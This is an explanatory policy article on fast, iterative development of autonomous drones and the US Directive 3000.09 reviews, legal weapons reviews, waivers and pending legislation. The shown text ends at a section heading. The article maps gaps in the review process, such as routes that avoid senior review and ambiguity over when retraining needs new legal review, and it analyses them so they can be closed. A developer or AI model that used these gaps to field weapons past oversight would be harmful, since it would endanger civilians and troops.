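# Fail-fast development and the safety rules for autonomous weapons

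## What "fail fast" means, and what the safety rules for weapons ask

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An example is a drone that circles over an area, recognises a tank and dives on it without anyone having picked out that tank. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Armed forces want more autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and partly because one person cannot steer fifty drones at once.

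Since 2025, leaders of the US Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon, which its own documents now also call the Department of War) have told weapons developers and buyers to move faster and accept more risk. Several drone makers already treat failed tests as a normal part of working quickly. Autonomous weapons must also satisfy safety rules, chief among them DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its guidelines are meant to make unintended engagements rare. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage.

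### Where fail fast comes from

"Fail fast" means trying early versions quickly, expecting them to fail, and changing them in response. Software teams made this approach common. A program costs almost nothing to copy, so a team can release a small unfinished piece, watch it break and correct it the same week. Older methods required the team to specify the whole product before writing any of it. Start-ups adopted the approach because a young company that spends years perfecting something nobody wants runs out of money. SpaceX applied it to large hardware. Between December 2020 and March 2021, the company lost four uncrewed Starship prototypes in a row during or just after landing attempts, and in May 2021 another landed intact.

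Fail-fast development assumes that each failure does so little harm that engineers can tolerate many of them. It also assumes that engineers will notice each failure and can correct it before the next trial. A crashed web page easily meets these conditions.

Small drones meet the first condition better than most weapons do, since a single drone costs little. The others are harder to meet. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, flew attack drones under jamming on a range in Alaska, where one hit a hill and another overshot its target and burned. The failures were obvious, but Trent Emeneker, who leads autonomy projects at the unit, told Defense News (2025) that it was too early to say why the drones had done badly, because jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways. Weapons developers also face an opponent who deliberately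 changes tactics, so a fault they have corrected may come back in another form.

In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that leading companies develop even physical products quickly and iteratively. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) examined how far the military departments were doing the same. Some officials from established weapons programmes told GAO that they did not think the approach applied to their programme or was feasible there.

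Newer firms had no such hesitation. In November 2025, a series of press reports described test failures at Anduril, a US company that makes drones and the software that commands them. Anduril responded in a statement to The Wall Street Journal for *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which Sherwood News reproduced. It described its model as "moving fast, testing constantly, failing often" and conceded that this helped its critics. Its blog post, quoted by DroneXL (2025), called such failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, Anduril also said the reported cases were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests.

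That last defence is weaker than it sounds, because an outsider can learn little from a count of tests without a success rate. DroneXL noted that the company's spokesperson gave none for Altius, one of the drones in question. A low share of failures doesn't settle the matter either, because the case for failing fast depends on what the engineers changed afterwards, and the public statements give little detail about that.

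### How it entered US weapons policy

In August 2023, under the previous administration, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, the Pentagon's first major effort to field cheap autonomous systems in large numbers. The plan was to field several thousand expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Hicks wanted platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. Hicks had also signed the reissued directive seven months earlier, so the same official was backing both faster fielding and the review of autonomous weapons. It was hard to tell from outside whether the two efforts were connected in practice. When Bajak asked if the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman would not say.

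In October 2025, *Fail fast, fight smarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described a "fail fast" mentality taking root in the Pentagon. The phrase is the reporter's, but Shannon Clark, who heads defence growth at the software contractor Palantir, expressed the same idea at the event the article covers. Clark said that government had been watching Silicon Valley and that the only way forward was "watching and failing and then learning from those mistakes".

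The policy texts of 2025 turn that attitude into orders. On 10 July Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo on small drones in which he wrote, "Our major risk is risk-avoidance." The memo orders a fail-fast way of working, though it doesn't use the phrase. Units are to buy in small lots and update their minimum requirements every few months. Troops at the front should be able to modify a drone within 24 hours. Software updates should go out within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a quick command approval. Crews are to log data each day so that engineers can retrain the drones' models overnight, and the Pentagon will rate contracting officers by how fast they deliver. Hegseth wrote that small drones resemble munitions more than aircraft, and that the services should account for them as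 consumables.

Hegseth's memo lets colonels and Navy captains in command test autonomous small drones on their own authority, but only non-lethal ones, in controlled environments and in coordination with the installation's commander. Hegseth also told the military departments to delete internal policies that overregulate small drones. That order does not cover Directive 3000.09, a higher-level policy that binds the departments, and nothing in the memo suspends the directive.

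Four months later Hegseth extended the argument to all weapons buying. In a speech on 7 November 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Hegseth at National War College*, he proposed to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or delivers something disappointing. Operational risk is the chance that troops fight without what they need. Hegseth argued that an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands today is better than a perfect one still in testing. This is the best argument for speed in weapons development, because delay also harms people by sending them into battle with older equipment or none.

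The two kinds of risk are linked. If developers save time by testing less, the people who use the weapon discover the missing 15 per cent, and it matters a great deal whether that shortfall is in range and battery life or in telling a military truck from a civilian one. In his speech, Hegseth praised "testing early and often" at certain stages but attacked "testing for the sake of testing", and he demanded that industry have a low tolerance for failure. Anduril's cheerful admission that it fails a lot seems at odds with that demand.

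The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published with the reforms, commits the department to "accept more risk" and to leave behind a culture of compliance. Technical experts would help reduce the testing that a weapon needs for certification. The military departments would again oversee testing for most programmes, with fewer test managers and more people running tests, and the Department of War would spend more on ranges and equipment. Programme managers would earn rewards if they "take risks that result in successful outcomes". That wording fits fail fast badly, because the method depends on people being willing to report early, instructive failures. The Department of War also wants Congress to fund awards for "appropriate risk taking", which might cover such failures.

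Critics have focused on the trade-off. Commenting on a draft of the plans in Breaking Defense (2025), one expert said that putting schedule first means sacrifices in cost, performance or both, and that Hegseth was not admitting it. The last two directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees realistic testing independently of the programmes, warned in War on the Rocks that cutting oversight while racing ahead could leave the force with tools "that fail when it matters most". They have an obvious attachment to their old office, but a Council on Foreign Relations commentary that takes Hegseth's side on risk also says the reforms will fail if they undermine the testing that shows whether new weapons work. Some cuts to testing are already under way. Mortin (2026), in *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops*, an article on the Army's own site,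 treats cuts to full-system testing as a fact that managers must now compensate for by other means.

Funding and organisation followed in 2026. Owen West, the contact named on the July 2025 drone memo and later director of the Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Drone Dominance Program would spend $1.1 billion over 18 months and hold four open competitions, with winning firms revising their drones alongside frontline testing units in weekly or monthly cycles. The department intends to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. It also asked Congress to increase funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions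 at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. He wants it to combine procurement with operations so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team under West, called Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. The team's memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial capability. A command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress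 does not pass it.

### Three separate checks

Against this stand three checks, which different people carry out for different reasons.

In the senior review, top Pentagon officials decide whether the department should develop, and later field, an autonomous weapon. They mainly ask whether commanders and operators keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. The directive exempts some kinds of weapons from this review.

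In the weapons legal review, a lawyer assesses whether armed forces could use the weapon lawfully, above all under the law of war. Semi-autonomous weapons and modifications to weapons also need this review.

Engineers and military testers use test and evaluation to find out whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an opponent trying to defeat it. The directive requires this whichever acquisition route a programme takes.

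A weapon can pass one of these and fail another. A shell full of poison gas would be illegal even if it landed exactly where its crew aimed it every time. Senior officials might still think a lawful and reliable autonomous weapon leaves too little to human judgment. So the good test-range record that fail-fast development produces at its best is only part of what a developer has to show.

### What the directive counts as failure

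The Department of Defense defines failure broadly in the directive, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as designed. It lists causes including coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so a miss still counts as a failure if the enemy caused it. The drone that hit the Alaskan hillside failed by this definition and by the engineers' own standard.

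But the directive does not require developers to prevent every such event. It defines minimising failure as "reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The definition expressly rules out reading this as a requirement that a weapon never engage anything. A crash on an empty range is not an unintended engagement.

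The directive sets no figure for acceptable risk. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could kill a crowd needs stronger evidence than one that could damage a truck. The directive also allows rapid change. Before a system is fielded, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is consistent with the drone memo, although the directive also requires new testing after changes.

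Calling a failure acceptable doesn't specify who it is acceptable to. When a prototype fails on a test range, the developer loses a drone and some time, and the people nearby knew they were at a test. When it fails while a unit is using it, the operator or nearby soldiers may be hurt, and they had little say in how finished it was when they received it. In combat, a failure can leave troops undefended or kill civilians, who had no say at all and whose deaths may never appear in the engineers' data.

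The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, and requires the second senior approval only for fielding. A unit that tries out a prototype in an exercise is therefore still testing it, even though its soldiers are already standing next to the weapon.

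## Finding out whether an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, and getting it

Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service takes its requirement for appropriate human judgment to mean wider human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites an example in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The main procedural hurdle for such a weapon is the senior review, so a developer first has to find out whether it applies.

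### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense's directive excludes several things, including cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It therefore does not apply to an unarmed surveillance drone, even one that flies autonomously.

For the weapons that remain, the test is who selects the target, meaning who identifies the particular target or group of targets to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon can search for possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even if someone watches and can stop it, in which case it is called "operator-supervised". A weapon that can run in either semi-autonomous or autonomous mode also counts as autonomous.

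A weapon's category depends on its intended use as well as its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so forces reportedly run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A developer can therefore get a product into service sooner by fielding it with a human decision built in and applying for the autonomous mode later. The directive allows for this, but turning a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one triggers the senior review unless an exemption applies, and commanders may not modify or use a weapon outside its approved category. If only a software setting or a standing order separates the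 two modes, that safeguard depends on the unit's discipline.

### The flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review. The process starts when someone proposes moving a weapon, or a modified version of one, into formal development or fielding. The programme then answers four questions.

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
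2. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends a crewed platform, or an installation with people in it, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and does it select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets?
3. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only materiel?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

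If any answer is yes, the programme continues under the ordinary acquisition rules. If all four answers are no, the programme goes to senior review, and if the reviewers refuse approval, the Pentagon may not develop or field the weapon.

The exemptions for defensive systems make practical sense. A ship's crew has no time to choose among twenty incoming missiles, and navies have used automatic guns against such attacks for decades. But the wording is narrow. The exemptions don't clearly cover a system guarding an unattended radar station, because the station has no personnel. The operator must also be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has malfunctioned, which is a demanding condition for a system designed to react faster than its operator.

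The military department or agency that owns the programme works through these questions itself, so the organisation that wants the weapon makes the first decision about whether anyone above it has to approve. The directive calls for a written record of any claim to an exemption, before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route the programme takes. The department can ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of government staff from the policy, legal, testing and military offices, but it does not have to.

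### One drone, three answers

For example, a commander might mark a ten-kilometre square on a map and launch a small armed drone that searches it for half an hour and dives on any tank it recognises. No person has picked out a tank, the drone isn't defending anything and it explodes on impact, so the answer to all four questions is no and the drone needs senior review. The limits on area and time will count in its favour in the review, because reviewers check for them, but they don't exempt it.

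An operator using the same drone might instead see a tank beside a barn on its video and mark it. If the drone then loses its radio link, follows the tank by itself and hits it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt, because the operator chose the target and the drone only carried out the attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators similarly selected the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their route and strike after losing the signal, according to Just Security.

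In the third case, engineers retrain the drone's recognition software on aircraft and put it into interceptors that guard an air base against incoming drones. An operator supervises and can call off any engagement. The system is autonomous because it selects its own targets, but it falls under the exemption for defending installations. If the army later sent the interceptors to hunt the crews launching the drones, the exemption would no longer apply, because crews aren't materiel and hunting them isn't local defence.

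A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but the directive requires the group to be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks. It expressly says that "a particular model of tank or aircraft" is not enough. A developer therefore can't treat a drone as semi-autonomous if the operator selects only a model of tank, say the T-72, and leaves the drone to find one.

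When an operator names only a tank model, the drone's software selects the target, because it decides which object fits the description. The operator hasn't looked at the tank the drone will hit. It could be a burnt-out wreck, a captured tank that friendly troops are now driving, or a tank parked beside a clinic. An operator who marks a column on the northern road has at least had the chance to notice such things.

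The 2023 text explicitly excludes broad classes, though Just Security says only that the examples "could suggest" this. Just Security's worry about groups that scatter is better founded. Suppose aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because the directive gives no time limit or distance after which a group stops being the one the operator selected. A developer who designs for this case and wants to claim the semi-autonomous exemption would do well to ask the working group about it early.

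### Who approves, and what they check

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who replaces the research under secretary. Requests go to the policy under secretary's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, and the working group supports the reviewers. The operational test office and the Pentagon's lawyers belong to that group but are not approvers. The directive sets no deadline for a decision.

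The officials verify seven things at each gate, which fall into five groups.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks for input. Its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise that judgment with the actual controls, doctrine and training. Training and doctrine explain the system's limits. Trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off. |
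| Failure and interference | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures. | Safety and security features are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use. |
| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action. | Testers have assessed the weapon under those conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly. |
| AI | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. | The use of AI will follow those principles. |
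| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | Lawyers have completed a full review. |

At the first gate, officials judge a design and plans, so a developer can pass despite many crashes, but not without a plan for testing against jamming, even if its prototype has never missed. At the second gate, they judge the weapon itself and the people who will use it.

The fielding list doesn't repeat the items on time and area limits or on risks to non-targets. Other parts of the directive and the legal review should cover both. But if engineers revise a design every few weeks, it may have changed a lot since officials last looked at those two points, so a careful reviewer would ask about them again.

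### How much can fail before the first gate

The first gate comes late, which benefits fail-fast developers. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering a weapon for production. By then a programme has normally been through technology maturation and risk reduction, a phase in which teams build and try out prototypes of the least certain parts. For other programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review at the end of that phase, where engineers show that the basic design is sound enough to work out in detail.

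In the months or years before that, a prototype can crash, chase a decoy or mistake a tractor for a tank without triggering a senior review. These failures may help later, because reviewers will ask how the design accounts for risks to non-targets, and a team that has watched its software confuse tractors with tanks can tell them more than a team that has only run demonstrations. The rest of the directive still applies in this period, since it covers designing and testing weapons as well as buying them. The services must design for human judgment from the start and may support only weapons that are consistent with the law and the directive's standards.

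This timetable suits a programme that settles its design once. But the drone purchases that Hegseth ordered in July 2025 involve small lots and requirements that change every few months, and a company that rewrites its targeting software each week may never hold a preliminary design review. The directive doesn't make clear when such a programme enters formal development. A cautious programme manager would ask for the senior review once the weapon's way of selecting targets was stable, but a less cautious one could argue for a long time that the design was still preliminary.

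The directive also leaves a gap for weapons that companies develop with their own money. It requires both reviews if the Pentagon is going to develop a weapon and then field it, which suggests that a weapon bought off the shelf would face only the second. The first review comes early enough to change a design cheaply, so a privately funded developer would have good reason to seek advice voluntarily at that stage.

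### When a unit tries a prototype in combat

Exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but combat use is harder to classify, because a commander might sincerely describe a prototype's first use against an enemy as an experiment.

Using a prototype in combat is better read as fielding. The directive defines fielding to include placing a weapon into operational use, whatever the acquisition approach, and names prototyping efforts among its examples. An attack on an enemy is an operational use even if engineers are collecting data from it. An autonomous prototype that falls outside the exemptions therefore needs the second approval, or a waiver, before a unit takes it into battle. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, have a separate duty to use weapons consistently with their testing, certification and approval.

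That still leaves two lawful ways to learn from combat without the senior review. A unit can use the prototype with an operator choosing every target. This tests the airframe, the radio link and the final approach, and the software can record which targets it would have chosen on its own. A company can also supply its weapon to a foreign military that is already at war. The directive binds the Pentagon, not other governments' forces, and it sends international sales and transfers through a separate process for technology security and foreign disclosure. Officials in that process could refuse the transfer, but they don't use the seven-item checklists.

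### The waiver for urgent military need

If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

A waiver covers the requirement for senior approval and the section that contains the checklists. On a plain reading, it leaves in place the duties to test weapons realistically, design them for human judgment and obtain a legal review, because the directive sets these out in other sections. However, the senior officials no longer have to verify that anyone has carried out those duties. In an emergency, that verification may have been the main thing preventing a programme from rushing the tests.

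The secretary must now notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The requirement is in section 130g of title 10 of the US Code, which the act added when it became law in December 2025. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09.

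The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress but gives Congress no veto, and the weapon may have been in use for a month by the time the committees receive a notice. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the Pentagon doesn't have to send an update if it extends a waiver past the period it first announced, and they recommend that Congress require one. An earlier law partly helps by requiring the Pentagon to report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including those with waivers. But Basumallik and colleagues warn that those reports might omit waivers from previous years.

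A July 2026 memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, puts one manager in charge of developing, buying and fielding unmanned and autonomous systems, apart from existing major programmes. That manager reports directly to the deputy secretary, who now both decides whether a weapon can skip the review and supervises the person responsible for getting many of those weapons into service quickly.

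### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that and keep it consistent with the memorandum's wider policy. That policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also calls for rigorous testing and says that military AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An official drafting the new directive could cite this policy to support either a looser or a stricter review.

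No new text had appeared publicly by 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so developers can read and plan around only the January 2023 version. The Pentagon may have a draft or an unpublished revision. A law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires it to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they should learn of a new text even if the public doesn't. Programmes about to apply should ask the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office which version applies. With yearly reviews, the text could also change between a weapon's first and second gates.

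The last revision came more than ten years after the 2012 directive and changed little. Garamone (2023), in the Pentagon's own article on it, described the directive's core as unchanged. Some members of Congress fear that the new revision will go further. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) also warned that if the United States could lose the use of an ally's bases over one such accident, an enemy would have a reason to cause one by deceiving a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too hastily.

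The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The draft would make the existing review a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record which targets it selected and why. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help fail-fast developers if they were allowed to read each other's entries. The committee also encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

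The draft would rely on the operational test office to confirm that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also doesn't mention the waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether it would survive. The House version is looser and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures for identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

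Neither version had become law by early December, and no agreed text had appeared. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, reported in September that the Senate bill had won a vote by 50 to 46, too few to bring it to the floor. POGO expected negotiators from the two chambers to work from the House bill and the committee's draft. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires.

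### Too weak or too slow

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, wants a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and does not consider a Pentagon policy a substitute. One argument for its view is that a department can rewrite or waive its own directive, and the order of June 2026 showed how quickly a president can demand a rewrite. The policy's key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has no fixed meaning. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had kept the phrase flexible on purpose, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That is a reasonable argument about warfare, but it gives developers no way to know in advance how much human judgment will be enough.

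In NSPM-11, the White House blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors kept deploying theirs. Hegseth issued guidance on counter-drone weapons in November 2026 to reform historically lengthy approval processes, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The senior review can't have caused most of those delays, though, because supervised systems that defend bases against drones are already exempt from it. Contracting, safety certification and airspace rules can also cause delays, and a shorter senior review would not reduce them.

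Just Security takes a middle position and argues for clearer definitions without an overhaul. This seems right for the procedure. The flow chart gives a definite answer in ordinary cases, and the checklists set out the evidence a developer should bring. The problems are in edge cases, such as the scattered tanks or the design that keeps changing, and a revision could fix these without weakening the rules. It could also set a time limit for decisions, which would address the complaint about speed more directly than new exemptions would.

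Outsiders can't tell whether the review is slow or lax. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It doesn't publish how many weapons it has reviewed or refused, or how long a decision takes. The annual reports to the defense committees should contain some of this information, so members of Congress are better placed than anyone else outside the Pentagon to judge which complaint is right.

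## Getting a legal review for a weapon that keeps changing

Many more developers will deal with a weapons lawyer than with the senior officials, because weapons that don't need the senior review still need the legal one. One legal review of a new rifle can remain valid for decades. But if engineers retrain a drone's software every week or two, the lawyer has to know which version the review covers.

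### Where the duty comes from

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined it to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For example, using an autonomous drone may be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town. The treaty doesn't specify a method, and states don't have to publish their reviews.

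The United States has not joined the protocol, and lawyers generally do not regard Article 36 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy. But states have also committed to obeying the law of war and not using unlawful weapons, and the Lieber Institute takes those commitments to imply a duty to assess new weapons. US practice is in any case older than the protocol. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) dates the policy to 1974.

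That policy is now in two Pentagon directives, 5000.01 on acquisition and 2311.01 on the law of war. Directive 3000.09 applies them to autonomy and makes the military departments responsible for a legal review whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover both domestic and international law. Rewriting these directives would not make an unlawful weapon lawful, because the bans come from treaties the United States has joined and from customary international law.

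### What the reviewer asks

The reviewer first checks whether a specific rule bans the weapon. Treaties ban poison gas, biological weapons and lasers designed to blind people, among other things, but no treaty bans autonomy as such. For most armed drones the answer depends on the warhead, so new software rarely changes it. One exception is an update that lets a drone land beside a road and explode when a vehicle passes. The drone then arguably meets the treaty definition of a mine, and the rules on mines apply even though the warhead is the same.

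The next question, also mainly about the warhead, is whether the weapon causes superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose. The standard example is a weapon that leaves fragments in a wound that X-rays cannot find.

The reviewer then asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot aim it at a particular military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. If the weapon passes that test, the reviewer must also consider whether troops could direct it at lawful targets in the places and ways they expect to use it. Autonomy makes this part of the review much harder because the drone's software does part of the aiming.

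| Question | Evidence for an autonomous weapon | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specific rule ban it? | The warhead, and every way in which the weapon can go off | A new warhead or a new way of waiting for targets |
| Does it cause superfluous injury? | The warhead's effects on people | A new warhead |
| Is it indiscriminate by nature? | Error rates for each type of target and each type of civilian object | Retraining the recognition software |
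| Can troops direct it at lawful targets in its expected use? | Behaviour outside the conditions it was trained for, and limits on time and area | Retraining, or a new region, season or enemy tactic |

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge whether a weapon is indiscriminate. A drone that makes the right choice in 95 of 100 trials is 95 per cent accurate whether its five mistakes were all attacks on burnt-out tanks, which would only waste warheads, or all attacks on buses, which would be a serious legal problem. The reviewer therefore needs the errors broken down by what the drone attacked, including the civilian objects it is likely to meet.

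The reviewer also needs to know how the software behaves when it encounters something unfamiliar. A model trained on summer pictures may do badly in snow, or when the enemy covers its vehicles with branches and netting. The reviewer especially needs to know whether the drone then returns to its operator for a decision or attacks whatever looks most like a tank. Testers can only find out by deliberately showing the software unfamiliar things.

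Limits on time and area matter because the law also governs each attack. Before attacking, a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and take precautions to reduce that harm. A drone can't make this judgment, so the commander has to make it beforehand for everything the drone might hit. That is feasible for one square kilometre over ten minutes, using recent pictures of the ground, but hardly feasible for fifty square kilometres over six hours, since a refugee column could walk into the area. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts negotiating at the United Nations, includes a similar test. It would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

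### Why the lawyer depends on the test record

A lawyer can learn most of what matters about an artillery shell from its design and from tables showing how far shots scatter. Learned software can't be reviewed this way, because engineers train the model on many examples and no line of its code defines a tank. Even the engineers have to test the model to find out what it will treat as a tank, so the test record is the best description of the weapon that the lawyer will get.

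Failed tests help a company here, as they do in the senior review, but only if its log records the software version, the conditions and the suspected cause of each failure. A company that keeps videos of the hits and deletes the rest loses evidence for its legal review. The Department of Defense requires that the people responsible for these weapons be able to audit the technology and its data sources, so a government lawyer has good grounds to ask for the whole log.

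Lawyers also have to know which tests to ask for. A field manual from the UN's disarmament research institute may help. The UN's disarmament office says the manual offers realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide a state's legal analysis (UNODA, 2026). A reviewer could pick the scenarios closest to a weapon's intended use and ask the developer for similar trials.

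### When the approved version is already out of date

Retraining a model on recent battlefield data usually makes it more useful, but even small changes to the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. If engineers add pictures of a new enemy armoured vehicle, the drone might recognise that vehicle well but also become more likely to mistake a fire engine for it, even though the engineers changed nothing related to fire engines. Testers who check only whether the drone recognises the new vehicle will miss this error.

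Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version for a review can take longer than building the next. Suppose testing each version takes six weeks and the company retrains the weapon every two weeks. When the lawyer approves version 4, the engineers are working on version 7, and troops may already have version 6. If the lawyer instead finds a fault in version 4, the later versions probably have it too, and the company must rework them all. Wood and Hamilton conclude that starting a review only when the weapon is ready to deploy leaves officials far behind the technology and makes each defect expensive to fix.

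The overnight retraining and front-line modifications that Hegseth ordered in July 2025 would shorten the cycle further. *Unleashing Drone Dominance*, a Lieber Institute article on weapons reviews under his drone memo, warns that this kind of innovation makes it harder to ensure that forces can use new weapons lawfully.

The rules don't make clear how large a change must be to need a new legal review. The directive sends an approved weapon back to senior officials if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved, but for the legal review it refers only to "modification". If every overnight retraining counted as a modification, one drone would need several hundred legal reviews a year, more than any legal office could do properly. If retraining never counted, a weapon could gradually turn into a different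 one without a new legal review.

A sensible threshold for a new legal review is a substantial change in the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use the weapon, as suggested by American wording that Brazil's delegate recalled at the UN talks. A new battery wouldn't require a review, but a retrained model would if tests showed that it had become more likely to target buses. Someone still has to run those tests after each update, so the threshold reduces the lawyer's work much more than the testers'.

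### Early reviews and approval with conditions

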